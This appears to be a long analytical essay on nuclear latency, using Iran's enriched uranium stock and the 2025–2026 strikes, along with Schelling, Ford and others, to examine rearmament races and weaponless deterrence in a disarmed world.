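Iran is a longer and harder test, because its enemies have attacked it twice while it had most of what it needed for a bomb. When Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, 184 kilograms enriched to 20 per cent and about six tonnes enriched to 5 per cent, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report to the agency's board. No other country that has renounced nuclear weapons under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has accumulated uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

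Power reactors mostly run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, and weapons-grade uranium is about 90 per cent. Sixty per cent sounds like two thirds of the way, but it is nearly all of it. Out of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235 and the other 993 are the heavier kind. To reach 60 per cent, a plant has to remove about 988 of the heavy atoms. To get from there to 90 per cent it has to remove only about 4 more. (Real plants also lose some uranium-235 on the way, which does not change the picture much.)

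The 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA's rule of thumb is that 25 kilograms of uranium-235 could make one bomb, so the stock would be enough for about ten.

Iran had therefore finished most of the slowest step before anyone attacked it. As far as anyone outside Iran knows, it had not finished the other steps. American intelligence agencies and the IAEA believe it stopped working on a warhead in 2003, though Israel and some experts think it secretly kept parts of that effort going. Iran has always denied wanting a bomb.

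### What the bombing did

Israel attacked Iran for 12 days in June 2025, and on 22 June the United States joined in by attacking the nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. The two countries destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be running, but they do not seem to have destroyed the enriched uranium. Most of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026), so a few people with ordinary vehicles could in principle move it.

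The same article cites an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, that between 265 and 287 kilograms of the material are under Isfahan, perhaps 80 at Fordow and the rest at Natanz. American intelligence agencies reportedly believe Iranians can still reach the Isfahan stock through a narrow opening, although the site is under constant surveillance.

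American officials disagreed in public about how far the bombing had set back Iran's nuclear programme. *Iran's real fortification at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt* (Croucher, 2026) lists their estimates. President Trump said the plants were obliterated and later that the programme was decades behind. The Defense Intelligence Agency, in a leaked assessment, put the setback at a few months. The defence secretary said years, and the Pentagon's spokesman settled on one to two years.

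The most useful estimates are of the time Iran would need for a whole weapon, including the enrichment that remained. Slattery, Landay and Banco of Reuters reported them in May 2026 from unnamed people familiar with the intelligence:

| When the estimate applied | Time Iran would need to build a weapon |
|---|---|
| Before the strikes of June 2025 | about 3 to 6 months |
| After those strikes | about 9 months to a year |
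| After two months of war in 2026 | unchanged |

If these estimates are right, the first campaign added between three and nine months. That is a short delay for a campaign that wrecked every enrichment plant known to be working, and the surviving uranium is the most likely reason.

The second campaign began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again. One declared aim was to stop Iran from building a bomb. Yet the estimate did not change, partly because American forces concentrated on conventional targets and Iran's leadership, and partly because few nuclear targets remained that they could easily and safely destroy. Eric Brewer, a former intelligence analyst who had led American assessments of the programme, told Slattery and colleagues that the uranium was probably too deep underground for American bombs to reach. American officials considered sending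 soldiers into the tunnels at Isfahan to take it.

Iran could be further from a bomb than these figures suggest. Israel has killed leading Iranian nuclear scientists, and David Albright, a former weapons inspector who runs the Institute for Science and International Security, doubts whether the survivors could be sure of building a bomb that worked. He said that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed". This know-how is the tacit knowledge that MacKenzie and Spinardi described, though they imagined it fading slowly, not being lost through assassination. Outsiders can't easily judge how much Iran has lost because they don't know how many trained people remain.

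### A programme nobody can inspect

IAEA inspectors stopped work in Iran on the day the first attack began. The agency had withdrawn all of them by the end of June 2025, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with it. The two sides agreed on new procedures in Cairo in September, but Iran declared them void in November. Iran let inspectors visit some sites that had not been bombed, until the war of 2026 interrupted those visits.

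In February 2026, three weeks before the new war, the agency told Iran that satellite images showed regular traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, and asked to check the uranium there. Iran refused, saying it could not apply normal safeguards while under threat. By early June the agency had carried out only one inspection since the war began, at the Bushehr power station, and had no information on the status of Iran's other declared facilities.

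Diplomacy has not got inspectors into Iran's bombed plants. In June, the United States and Iran agreed on 60 days of talks to settle the details of a deal, and the IAEA's head expected inspections to happen, according to PBS's *Dispute over nuclear inspections shows how U.S. and Iran are negotiating*. On 9 September, the agency's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council, with Russia and China against. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) says the council is unlikely to act because both countries can veto its decisions. That month, President Pezeshkian said Iran would accept verification, but only as part of a wider agreement.

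One of the two places that worry outsiders most is a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran told the IAEA about it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there the next morning, when the bombing started. They have still not seen it. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), describing a confidential report of 13 November, says the agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains any uranium.

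The other is Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz. Israel and the United States believe Iran moved thousands of centrifuges there after the first strikes, as Croucher recounts, and in November Trump was considering attacking it. Construction there had surged by September, according to a Center for Strategic and International Studies study reported in Iran International's *Construction surges at suspected Iran nuclear site* (2026).

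Iran blames its attackers for all this. Its ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, argued on 19 November that holding Iran responsible would reverse cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster Press TV. Iranian officials also suspect that inspectors would help the United States find out how well its bombs had worked. That fear has some basis, since a full inspection would show an attacker what had survived.

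### Has Iran decided to build?

On 16 November 2026, Stephen concluded in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* that there was no verified evidence that Iran had used the absence of inspectors to move towards a bomb. The same day, Iran's deputy foreign minister said inspectors would stay out of the damaged sites until the war had permanently ended. A day earlier, Mohammad Javad Larijani, a former adviser to the supreme leader, had said that Iran might enrich uranium to 90 per cent for propulsion systems, but this was not an official decision.

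Lack of evidence means less when nobody can inspect the places where evidence would be. But the timing also gives reason to doubt that Iran made an all-out dash for a bomb. If Iran had decided to build a weapon right after the strikes of June 2025, and the American estimate was right, it would have had one between March and June 2026. By mid-November 2026, 17 months had passed. Iran was at war for much of that time and had strong reason to reveal any bomb it had, since a bomb can't deter enemies who don't know about it. Either the leaders held back, or they tried and were delayed by the attacks or a shortage of skill.

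The American estimates also suggest that Iran had not started building a weapon. They measure how long Iran would need to build one once it decided to, so they don't shrink over time unless Iran is working on one. In May 2026 the analysts still thought Iran would need up to a year.

Iran may have held back because retrieving the cylinders would be dangerous with enemies watching the entrance, and because it might also lose the uranium if a dash for a bomb failed. The stock is also useful in negotiations, as long as Iran might give it up. Uncertainty about what survived gives Iran some protection by itself. Croucher argues that it makes it harder for an attacker to verify success and turns each new strike into a political fight in Washington. These explanations fit the record, but they are inferences, because Iran's leaders have offered no explanation except that they do not want a bomb.

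Iran's restraint may not last. The war killed Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader who had publicly declared nuclear weapons forbidden, and his son Mojtaba has taken over. Iran was attacked even though it had stopped short of building a bomb, and Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) suggests that Iran's case for a weapon may be growing as the fighting goes on.

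### Two rushed and three waited

| State | What it had at the start | Time from decision to weapon | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, 1967 | separated plutonium and a design | three weeks at most | assembled a device; won the war without using it |
| Iraq, 1990 to 1991 | reactor fuel and an unfinished design | about eight months planned | bombing interrupted the work; the war ended first |
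| India and Pakistan, before 1998 | weapons ready to assemble | days, by a CIA director's estimate | no confirmed assembly in a crisis; tested in peacetime |
| Iran, 2025 to 2026 | uranium at 60 per cent, no known warhead work | nine months to a year, by American estimates | no verified decision to build |

Being close to a bomb shortened the time needed to build one in every case, but it does not explain which states went ahead. India and Pakistan needed the least time and held back, while Iraq was much further away and started within weeks. The leaders of Israel and Iraq already wanted a weapon and thought they might soon be fighting for survival. Iran's leaders could also say that their survival was at stake, but there is no sign that they decided to build a bomb. War therefore makes building one more tempting, but leaders may still decide against it.

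Bombing halted the Iraqi programme and set Iran's back by some months, but it also gave both countries new reasons to want a weapon and to hide the work. After Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq put more people and money into its search for a bomb and hid the work from inspectors. Iran has moved its work into underground facilities.

### How far this carries over to great powers

A great power would be much harder to disarm by bombing than Iran. Russia has about ten times Iran's territory, and the United States and China each have about six times. American bombers met little opposition when they struck the Iranian plants in June 2025, but no attacker could count on that over Russia or China. The amounts of material differ even more. Iran had less than half a tonne of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, while the world stock of highly enriched uranium is some 1,240 tonnes, most of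 it in Russia and the United States. If a disarmed world kept even a small fraction of that stock in guarded stores, an attacker would have to destroy or seize nearly all of what was kept to prevent a bomb. In Iran, a few hundred kilograms are still unaccounted for after two campaigns.

A great power at war with another would also be a stronger attacker than Israel, with more missiles and probably many more targets on its list from the first day. Its strikes might not stop the other side from rebuilding, but judging by the Iranian figures, they could delay it by months. But a former nuclear power would at first have experienced weapon designers, which Iran lacks, and could repair the damage faster.

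A first bomb would give a state a greater advantage in a disarmed world than it would have given Iran or Iraq, and this is the most important difference between the cases. Iran and Iraq both faced the United States, which had thousands of nuclear weapons, and Israel, which almost everyone believes has its own. A single Iranian or Iraqi bomb might have deterred an invasion, but firing it would have exposed the country to destruction. In a disarmed world, the first state to finish a bomb would for a while be the only one with a nuclear weapon, so states would be more tempted to rush than Iran has been. Iranian restraint is therefore weak evidence that a disarmed great power would be equally patient.

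Israel in 1967 is the closer parallel to a disarmed world. Its Arab enemies had no nuclear weapons, so the first bomb in the region would have been the only one, although Egypt's Soviet backers had many. Israel built its device within weeks. This is the best single piece of evidence that a capable state would do the same in a disarmed world, but it is only one case and rests partly on one man's recollection. Israel also kept its bomb in reserve when no one else in the fight had one, though it was winning so quickly that it hardly had to decide whether to use it.

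Iran shows that war can stop the inspections a disarmed world would rely on to assure each country that the others were not rebuilding. Inspectors there stopped work on the first day of the war, and seventeen months later they still could not say where the uranium was. If the same happened between disarmed great powers, each would lose track of the other's nuclear material when it most wanted to know about it, and neither would have nuclear weapons to fall back on in the meantime.

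## The race to rearm in a disarmed world

Schelling thought that great powers in this position would all start building bombs, and that whichever finished first would use its lead to attack or coerce the others. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on his work, calls him the acknowledged father of strategic stability, the idea that governments should arrange their weapons so that nobody gains by striking first. In a 1962 article, "The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament", he asked what would happen to that stability if there were no weapons. He returned to the question in 2009 because, he wrote, none of the new disarmament proposals he had read mentioned what would happen in a major war.

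His argument has four steps:

1. A major war could still happen after disarmament.
2. Every government would have to assume that its rivals would rebuild nuclear weapons in such a war.
3. Each would therefore start rebuilding as soon as war broke out or looked likely.
4. The first to finish could use its few weapons to stop the others from finishing.

Schelling concluded that in a disarmed world, a dozen or so countries would have "hair-trigger mobilization plans" to rearm and would rehearse attacks on each other's nuclear plants. He expected every crisis to be a nuclear crisis.

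### War and cheating after disarmament

Schelling warns that disarmed powers could still go to war, since major war "always did" happen in a world without nuclear weapons. But a disarmed world would differ from the world before nuclear weapons. Reppy and Kelleher (2017), in *Stability at Low Nuclear Numbers*, cite the political scientist Harald Müller, who expects disarmament to be a slow process that changes institutions and relations between states. Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, a direct response to Schelling, adds that powers that had agreed to disarm would already be on better terms and would have set up a way to respond quickly to violations with conventional force.

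This point is fair for the first years after disarmament, but it gets weaker with time because the treaty would have to outlast the governments that signed it. Russia annexed Crimea only five years after President Obama called for a world without nuclear weapons in Prague in 2009.

Enforcing the treaty against a great power would be difficult too. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling doubted that an international force could credibly threaten a major country that had begun to rearm (quoted at length in Isegoria's 2026 blog post *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it*). Ford cites RAND analysts who could imagine a quick conventional operation against a state like North Korea but could hardly imagine one against China or Russia.

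Governments would expect their rivals to rebuild partly because cheating looks easy. Schelling noted that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator, and he thought only the fear of a whistle-blower might stop a government from hiding some. He expected a "responsible" government to make sure it had material for an emergency and to assume others would do the same. Bollfrass replies that only the United States and Russia could conceivably hide what they would need to stay close to a weapon. If that is right, the race would be limited to the two countries with the most experience of building bombs.

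A hidden bomb would also matter far more than it does now. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Ten secret warheads would have added less than one per cent to either arsenal, but in a disarmed world they would give their owner a monopoly. Ford recounts that Herman Kahn, one of the first nuclear strategists, argued in 1960 that a violation matters little when arsenals are large, while complete disarmament works only if nobody cheats.

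The fear about a disarmed world is that the better-prepared government would rebuild its nuclear weapons first, strike first and win. Strategists call this problem the instability of small numbers. The political scientist Charles Glaser revisited it in a 2008 paper that Schelling lists among the few works to question the goal of total disarmament. *Nuclear Disarmament*, a collection to which Glaser contributed, cites him on why supporters of deterrence worry as arsenals shrink.

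Disarmament might become unstable well before countries reach zero weapons. Miles argues that when each side has fewer missiles, finding and destroying the enemy's becomes more useful, and missile defences have fewer to stop. A first strike that offers no advantage today could become tempting. George Lewis, whom Reppy and Kelleher cite, expects this instability once the largest powers have fewer than 500 weapons each, unless governments limit missile defences.

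### Starting before the other side

People who fear a rearmament race often compare it with the summer of 1914. European armies then relied on reservists, and railways could carry them to the frontier in a few days. In the extracts on Isegoria, Schelling explains that a country took the same steps to defend itself as to attack its neighbour, so each side saw the other's precautions as a threat. Russia could mobilise its whole army, which would alarm Germany, or only the part facing Austria. Partial mobilisation would leave Russia exposed because it could not then switch to full mobilisation. Germany's war plan depended on winning quickly, before the slower Russian army was ready. Ford writes that any one power's decision to mobilise therefore amounted to a decision for total war.

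Rebuilding nuclear weapons would also be ambiguous, because a government acting out of fear would take the same steps as one planning an attack. A government that builds more slowly than its rival would have a reason to start first.

Rearmament would probably be slower than the mobilisations of 1914, when Germany declared war on Russia two days after the tsar ordered general mobilisation. The shortest estimates for rebuilding a nuclear weapon are days or weeks, and most are months or years, which would give diplomats longer to stop a race. A half-finished bomb is also useless, whereas an army that has reached the frontier can attack at once. The extra time would help most in a crisis, because great powers already at war would probably use it to build bombs.

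Kahn thought a broken treaty could lead to a preventive war. A side that got well ahead, by cheating or by rearming faster, might believe it was performing "a great public service" by stopping the race before a new balance of terror arose. The surest way to stop it would be to defeat the opponent. Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international relations who thought nuclear weapons kept the peace, reached a similar conclusion. He argued that second-strike forces had removed the temptation to move first, and that relying on the ability to rebuild would bring it back. Ford reports both arguments. He is sceptical of disarmament but treats the ability to rebuild as a possible aid to reducing arsenals.

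Waltz also expected governments to worry constantly that rivals could rebuild faster. In a study of nuclear rivalry, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) puts abolition under the heading "disarmed competition", and states could compete on speed. They might choose cruder designs that factories could produce sooner. Kahn, in Ford, gave the example of an American tank whose best turret was a single casting. Only a few foundries could make one, so a country preparing for a sudden build-up would do better with a turret made in several pieces.

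Some great powers would start with an advantage. Russia regularly remakes its warheads, while the United States has maintained the ones it already built, so Russia can probably produce far more plutonium cores a year. A treaty could in theory slow the faster states down, but Ford doubts that governments could agree on how to equalize rearmament speeds between such different and secret industries, or keep them equal as technology changed.

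Leaders might also start rearming later than Schelling expected. David Kay, a former weapons inspector whom Ford cites, observed that governments often avoid finding violations because they would then have to act on them. Between the world wars, Allied inspectors ignored evidence that Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles. Peter Wilson, one of the RAND analysts, wondered which American president would restart production if doing so set off rearmament around the world. The race would start late if both sides hesitated, but if only one did, the other would gain a lead.

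### The choice as a game

A simple game with invented numbers shows how much suspicion it takes to start the race. Two equally strong states, A and B, each decide whether to rearm without knowing what the other has decided. The table gives the value of each outcome to A, and B's payoffs mirror them.

| | B abstains | B rearms |
|---|---|---|
| A abstains | 10 | 0 |
| A rearms | 8 | 4 |

Both states like mutual restraint best. Rearming alone brings some advantage, but it costs money and breaks a treaty that A values, so its payoff is only 8. The worst outcome is being the only state without a bomb.

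Let *q* be the chance, in A's estimate, that B will rearm. A's expected payoffs are then:

- if A abstains: 10(1 − *q*) + 0*q* = 10 − 10*q*
- if A rearms: 8(1 − *q*) + 4*q* = 8 − 4*q*

A does at least as well by abstaining as by rearming if 10 − 10*q* is at least 8 − 4*q*, which means *q* is at most one third. If A thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that B will rearm, abstaining is worth 8 and rearming 7.2. If B then expels its inspectors and A's estimate rises to 40 per cent, abstaining is worth 6 and rearming 6.4. A now rearms, although it would still prefer a world in which neither did. B can do the same calculation about A, so A also has to consider how likely B thinks A is to rearm.

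A war could raise the value of being the only state with a bomb, say from 8 to 12. Rearming would then be worth 12(1 − *q*) + 4*q*, or 12 − 8*q*, which is more than 10 − 10*q* for every possible value of *q*.

| B's chance of rearming | A abstains | A rearms, sole bomb worth 8 | A rearms, sole bomb worth 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 7.6 | 11.2 |
| one third | 6.7 | 6.7 | 9.3 |
| 50% | 5 | 6 | 8 |

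With the higher payoff, A rearms even if it is certain that B will not. B reasons the same way, so both end up with 4 when they could have had 10. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. With the lower payoff, the states were playing an *assurance game*, in which good inspections could keep both disarmed by keeping suspicion low. Reassurance does not help in the wartime version, because A wants the bomb whatever B does.

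More rivals would make restraint harder to sustain. If A faced five states that decided independently, each with an 8 per cent chance of rearming, the chance of at least one rearming would be about 34 per cent. If a bomb in any rival's hands would be equally bad for A, that chance would be high enough for A to rearm even with the lower payoff.

The game leaves out what happens after the first move. Suppose A could detect B's programme and catch up before B did much damage, so that being caught without a bomb was worth 3 instead of 0. With the lower payoff for a monopoly, A would abstain unless it thought B's chance of rearming was above two thirds. With the higher payoff of 12, A would still always rearm, but a temporary monopoly would probably not be worth that much if the other side could catch up so easily. The result therefore depends heavily on how much the first state to rearm could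 do before the second did.

### Equal rivals would not finish together

Even if both states began rearming on the same day with the same resources and plan, they would finish at different times because each would have its own accidents and lucky shortcuts.

As an illustration, suppose each state's build time varies independently around the same average, in a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of two months. About two thirds of build times then fall within two months of the average. The difference between the two states' times is also normally distributed, with a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.83 months. The average gap, whichever state is ahead, is:

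2.83 × √(2/π) ≈ 2.3 months

In nearly half of such races, the winner would lead by more than two months, and in about one in six, by more than four. A lead of 2.3 months is more than three times the 21 days between the Trinity test and Hiroshima.

A government might start rearming before a war because, in the same model, a head start of one month would raise its chance of finishing first from 50 to 64 per cent, and two months would raise it to 76 per cent.

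The standard deviation is a guess, and the average gap is about 1.13 times whatever value is chosen. States that only had to reassemble stored parts might vary by a few days and finish a few days apart. Problems that affected both programmes equally would narrow the gap, as would good spying by the slower side, while successful bombing by the leader would widen it.

### What the leader could do with its lead

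Schelling thought the first state to rearm might bomb its rival's nuclear plants, keep building weapons, and demand surrender. It might try to kill the enemy's leaders first. Or it might only threaten to attack unless the rival stopped work and let in "inspectors" or "saboteurs" to find its laboratories and hidden material. He noted that people still speculate about whether the United States should have bombed Berlin if Germany had held out, and then demanded that Germany admit inspectors to find and destroy any bomb programme.

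Every government that did these things would call them self-defence. The winner of the race might get its way just by threatening a nuclear attack, so winning would not always lead to nuclear use.

The attacks could also begin before anyone had a bomb. Schelling wrote in 1966, in a passage on Isegoria, that high explosives, commandos or saboteurs might be enough to destroy nuclear plants, which both sides would protect "like the king in chess". A state could win such a war without defeating the enemy's army if it won the race to rearm. This gives governments another reason to start a war early, but the attacks might delay nuclear use, because each side would be wrecking the other's plants while trying to finish its own.

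Whether the country that rearms first would use its bomb depends on whether its rival's plants are vulnerable, whether each side can observe the other's progress, and whether a few weapons could decide the war. Schelling's conclusion holds only if all three are broadly true.

### Could the rival's plants survive?

To stop a nuclear missile on a submarine at sea, an enemy has to find and destroy the submarine or the missile. Ford compares this with a warhead in pieces in one place, a missile in another and an empty submarine in port. An attacker could stop that weapon by destroying the assembly plant, the missile store or the harbour, or by cutting the links between them, so the defender would have to protect every site and link.

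A good disarmament treaty would require each state to show inspectors where its nuclear plants and stores were, and the same information would give an attacker a list of targets. Mazarr, who supported virtual arsenals, conceded that verification and survival "trade off fairly directly".

The physicists Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz think tunnels could protect a country's ability to rebuild. Ford answers that saving separate pieces in deep caverns is not enough if the country can no longer bring them together. His argument is good for a state that wants to rebuild an arsenal, but less convincing for one that needs only a few bombs to retaliate, since it could put some finished parts and a small workshop underground.

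Schelling's argument contains a tension. If a government can hide plutonium in a refrigerator, its enemy cannot be sure of destroying it by bombing the known plants. Easy cheating gives states more reason to start a race, but it also makes a strike more dangerous for the state that is ahead, because a hidden bomb might survive and be used in retaliation.

Mazarr thought the winner of the race would hold its fire, and considered it "highly unlikely" that states would plan to launch rebuilt weapons as soon as they had assembled them. Ford sees no basis for this confidence. Unless the loser's plants were entirely safe from attack, the winner would have a strong reason to strike while it could, whatever its official doctrine.

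American behaviour in 1945 partly supports Ford. Under the strike order of 25 July, the air force was to drop further bombs on Japan as soon as they were ready, though President Truman stopped this on 10 August, after Japan had offered to surrender. But Japan had no bomb to retaliate with, and a leader who suspected that the enemy had hidden one would have much more reason for caution.

Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command systems, expected the race to become more stable over time. He thought that some forces would gradually return to readiness and, together with inactive weapons that were safe from attack, act as "ballast" for the rest of the crisis. Ford finds this an astonishing concession from a supporter of disarmament. He asks why states should give up nuclear weapons if having them makes a race more stable.

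That rebuttal weakens Blair's case for disarming more than it weakens his prediction. Two rivals that each had a few well-hidden bombs might well be calmer than two that were about to get them. But Blair's steady phase begins only once both sides have weapons that would survive an attack. The danger Schelling described comes earlier, when only one side has a bomb, so Blair's argument helps only if the slower side gets through that period.

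### Would each side know who was ahead?

A government can know where an enemy's plants are without knowing how close they are to producing a bomb. Schelling expected intelligence agencies in a disarmed world to give the highest priority to the location and readiness of those plants. The agencies' record is mixed. According to Blair's account in Ford, the Soviet Union apparently raised the alert level of its nuclear forces in several Cold War crises without American intelligence noticing. A small workshop could be harder to watch than a missile force.

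Poor information would affect the decisions to rearm and to fire differently. A government that could not see what a rival was doing would probably assume the worst and start building. A government that had just finished its first bomb would have to decide whether to use it without knowing if the enemy had finished one too. It might wait for fear of retaliation, or fire at once for fear that the enemy was about to. Crisis stability depends on removing the fear of an imminent enemy strike, and neither secrecy alone nor inspections that ended when the war began could remove it.

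A state that wanted to rebuild its arsenal quickly would have to practise, and Ford warns that inspectors might not be able to tell an exercise from actual rearmament. A drill held during a crisis could therefore start a race to rearm.

Haste and lack of practice would also raise the risk of accidents. Blair thought that crews with no recent experience of fitting warheads to missiles would make more mistakes. Even the US Air Force, which had never given up its weapons, made a serious one in 2007, when a bomber flew from North Dakota to Louisiana carrying nuclear cruise missiles that its crew did not know were there. Reppy and Kelleher report that the base took 36 hours to realise the missiles were missing. In a race to rearm, such mistakes could lead to a nuclear explosion that no leader had ordered.

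### Would a few bombs be enough?

Bollfrass disputes that a handful of nuclear weapons would let one country dictate terms to the rest. Following the writer Ward Wilson, he argues that nuclear weapons are good at destroying cities, but that destroying cities has never won a war. In the American Civil War, the Union burned Atlanta and captured Richmond, the Southern capital, but the war ended only when Union forces had surrounded the Confederate armies. Small numbers of nuclear weapons are not very good at defeating armies.

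Japan surrendered within days of losing two cities to atomic bombs, but this is poor evidence that two bombs would make an undefeated great power give up. Japan had already nearly lost the war, and the Soviet Union entered the war against it in the same week. Historians still argue about whether the bombs or the Soviet entry mattered more.

Much would depend on the kind of bomb. The 1966 passage on Isegoria describes a side that expected to be first with "a few dozen megatons". Even two dozen megatons is about 1,600 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. A former nuclear power that could rebuild its old hydrogen bombs might produce that much with a few dozen weapons. A state that had to start with crude uranium bombs would have far less explosive power, and its first few bombs might not be decisive against an enemy the size of Russia or the United States.

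Missile defences could make a small arsenal even less effective. Keith Payne, a supporter of such defences, argued that they could stop an enemy that had got ahead from destroying a country's ability to rebuild its arsenal. But if the enemy had defences too, the slower country would need a larger arsenal before it could retaliate. Ford concludes that defences might help in some cases and do harm in others.

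Bollfrass's objection is weaker when applied to an attack on nuclear plants than to the bombing of cities. If the state ahead in the race could use its first bombs to keep the enemy from building any, it would not need them to defeat the enemy's army, and it could keep producing bombs until it had an arsenal. But the first bombs would have to destroy most of what the enemy needed to rebuild, so the argument depends again on how well the plants could survive.

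Bollfrass also argues that leaders in a disarmed world would not feel this temptation, because they would never have given up nuclear weapons if they still thought such weapons could win wars. But they might have disarmed for other reasons, such as fear of an accident or of a war that destroyed both sides. Even a government that doubts nuclear weapons can win wars could be terrified of a nuclear attack on its capital.

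If a few bombs could not settle the war, the two sides might have more to gain from a bargain. Schelling suggested a crash "rearmament agreement" under which all sides would build small arsenals, just large enough to deter an attack, and let the disarmament inspectors check them. Being ahead would then matter much less. But the leading side would have to give up its lead and convince the other side that it had done so.

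## Whether the ability to rebuild can deter

Schelling's rearmament agreement would calm a race that had already begun, but other writers think the race could be prevented. A government that cheats or attacks cannot count on staying ahead if its victims also know how to build the bomb, so the knowledge that would make a war turn nuclear sooner might also discourage anyone from starting one. Strategists call this *weaponless deterrence*, which means deterring an attack with the ability to build nuclear weapons rather than with existing ones.

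### From shared plants to shared knowledge

The idea dates from the first plan for controlling the bomb. In March 1946 a committee under two American officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, proposed that an international authority should own the world's dangerous nuclear plants. The committee conceded that guards could not stop a government from seizing the plants. It also saw that the plants that had made the first bombs were all in the United States, so other countries would have to trust American intentions or start secret programmes. Its solution, Ford recounts, was to spread the plants among the rival powers, so that if one country seized the plants on its territory, the others could seize theirs and the first would gain no lasting advantage.

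Nobody has tried this plan. The United States proposed a version of it to the United Nations in June 1946, but the Soviet Union suspected that it would preserve the American nuclear monopoly and declined to endorse it.

Jonathan Schell, an American writer who campaigned against nuclear weapons, revived the idea in *The Abolition* (1984). Earlier schemes for abolition had seemed to need a world government to punish countries that cheated. Schell thought that surviving nuclear knowledge made one unnecessary. If a country secretly rebuilt its arsenal, the countries it threatened would rebuild theirs, restoring the balance of terror. Schell wrote that "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation". He thought leaders would foresee the danger and stop at an earlier stage than they do when both sides already have weapons.

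Schell relied on more than knowledge. His treaty would let countries maintain defined preparations for rearming, which would have to be safe from a first strike. He also wanted missile defences, because a cheating country's first weapons would be few and untested, while the defences could be large and thoroughly tested.

Kahn, who feared that disarmament could lead to preventive war, accepted part of this reasoning. A country that can rearm quickly takes less risk in signing a treaty, because a cheat would gain less by breaking it. The United States already acts on a modest version of the idea. It has long kept spare warheads in case relations with its rivals get worse, and in 2010 the Obama administration said that modernising the weapons factories would let it keep fewer of them. But a factory can easily replace some spare warheads when thousands of others are ready to use, so this policy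 is little evidence of whether factories would be enough by themselves.

Drell and Jeanloz extended weaponless deterrence to countries that could not rebuild. Such a country could ally with a former nuclear power and rely on that ally's capacity to rearm, as Japan relies on American weapons today. They thought this "plausible and effective", but added that it was not yet clear whether a world without nuclear weapons would be stable. They also took some encouragement from the 1972 treaty, which bans biological weapons even though the technology for making them is widespread. Ford replies that this treaty has no inspection system and that some members have kept secret programmes. Few governments would accept a nuclear treaty with the same weaknesses.

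### Deterring a cheat and deterring a war

Waltz's reply to Schell was that "factories cannot deter factories from producing their goods". Only the finished goods could deter anyone.

Waltz's claim seems too strong when applied to cheating. A government tempted to cheat has to consider how long its lead would last and what it could do in that time. It would have little to gain if its rivals would finish their own bombs a month later and it could not destroy their plants. Waltz is right if the lead is long enough to exploit, because the first-mover problem then returns. Factories can therefore discourage cheating, but only if they can produce bombs quickly and are hard to destroy.

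Ford also questions Schell's assumption that a cheat wants a nuclear monopoly and would be disappointed to end up in a balance of terror. A country that feared its neighbour's tanks and aircraft might prefer a balance of terror to having no nuclear weapons on either side, in which case the threat that the neighbour would rebuild too would not deter it. This could apply to a great power. O'Hanlon (2010), in *Thinking About Global Zero*, suggests that Russia may feel a greater need for nuclear weapons than it did in the Cold War, because Western conventional forces are now superior.

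Deterring a war is harder than deterring cheating. Waltz gave the Cold War example of a "Hamburg grab", in which an aggressor seizes a city before the other side has mobilised and then stays there. Once the victim has rebuilt its nuclear weapons, it can recover the city only by threatening nuclear war over something it has already lost. Experts at the American weapons laboratories told Ford they had a similar worry, that an attacker could plan a campaign to finish just before the victim's first bomb was ready.

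A country can be conquered before it has time to rebuild a bomb. Germany and the Soviet Union overran Poland in little more than a month in 1939, and Iraq controlled Kuwait within a week in 1990. Only a country with stored fissile material and an experienced weapons staff could hope to build a bomb that quickly.

Great powers are much harder to conquer. Nobody could overrun Russia, China or the United States in a month, so each would probably keep enough territory and industry to rebuild. But a quick attack could take a border province or an ally, and a threat to start a nuclear war months later on behalf of an ally is especially hard to believe. Waltz noted that the United States had struggled to make its promises to allies credible even when it had many thousands of warheads. He thought that a promise that depended on factories to build the weapons would "find no credit abroad".

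Ford points out that even existing weapons are an imperfect deterrent to small land grabs. But the delay in rebuilding makes the problem worse. Weaponless deterrence should therefore work best when an aggressor expects a long war, which gives aggressors a reason to plan a short one. If a war planned to be short dragged on, both sides would have time to build nuclear weapons.

### Threatening with a bomb that does not exist

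In March 1977 Ivan Kukoč, a Yugoslav general, announced that his country had built up a powerful industrial and research base. He warned that if anyone attacked, Yugoslavia would arm itself with nuclear weapons and a third world war would follow. He said that whether Yugoslavia had to start making a bomb "depends least of all on Yugoslavia".

The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann has worked out the fullest theory of such threats. Fuhrmann (2024), in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, distinguishes three ways in which a latent nuclear state might deter an enemy:

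| Mechanism | What the enemy has to fear | When it would happen | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence by proliferation | the state will build a bomb | after a delay | Egypt's president said in 1961 that Egypt would get nuclear weapons if Israel built them |
| Deterrence by delayed attack | the state will build a bomb and use it | days, months or even a few years later | Japan, which American military intelligence thought in 1999 could have a crude bomb within a year |
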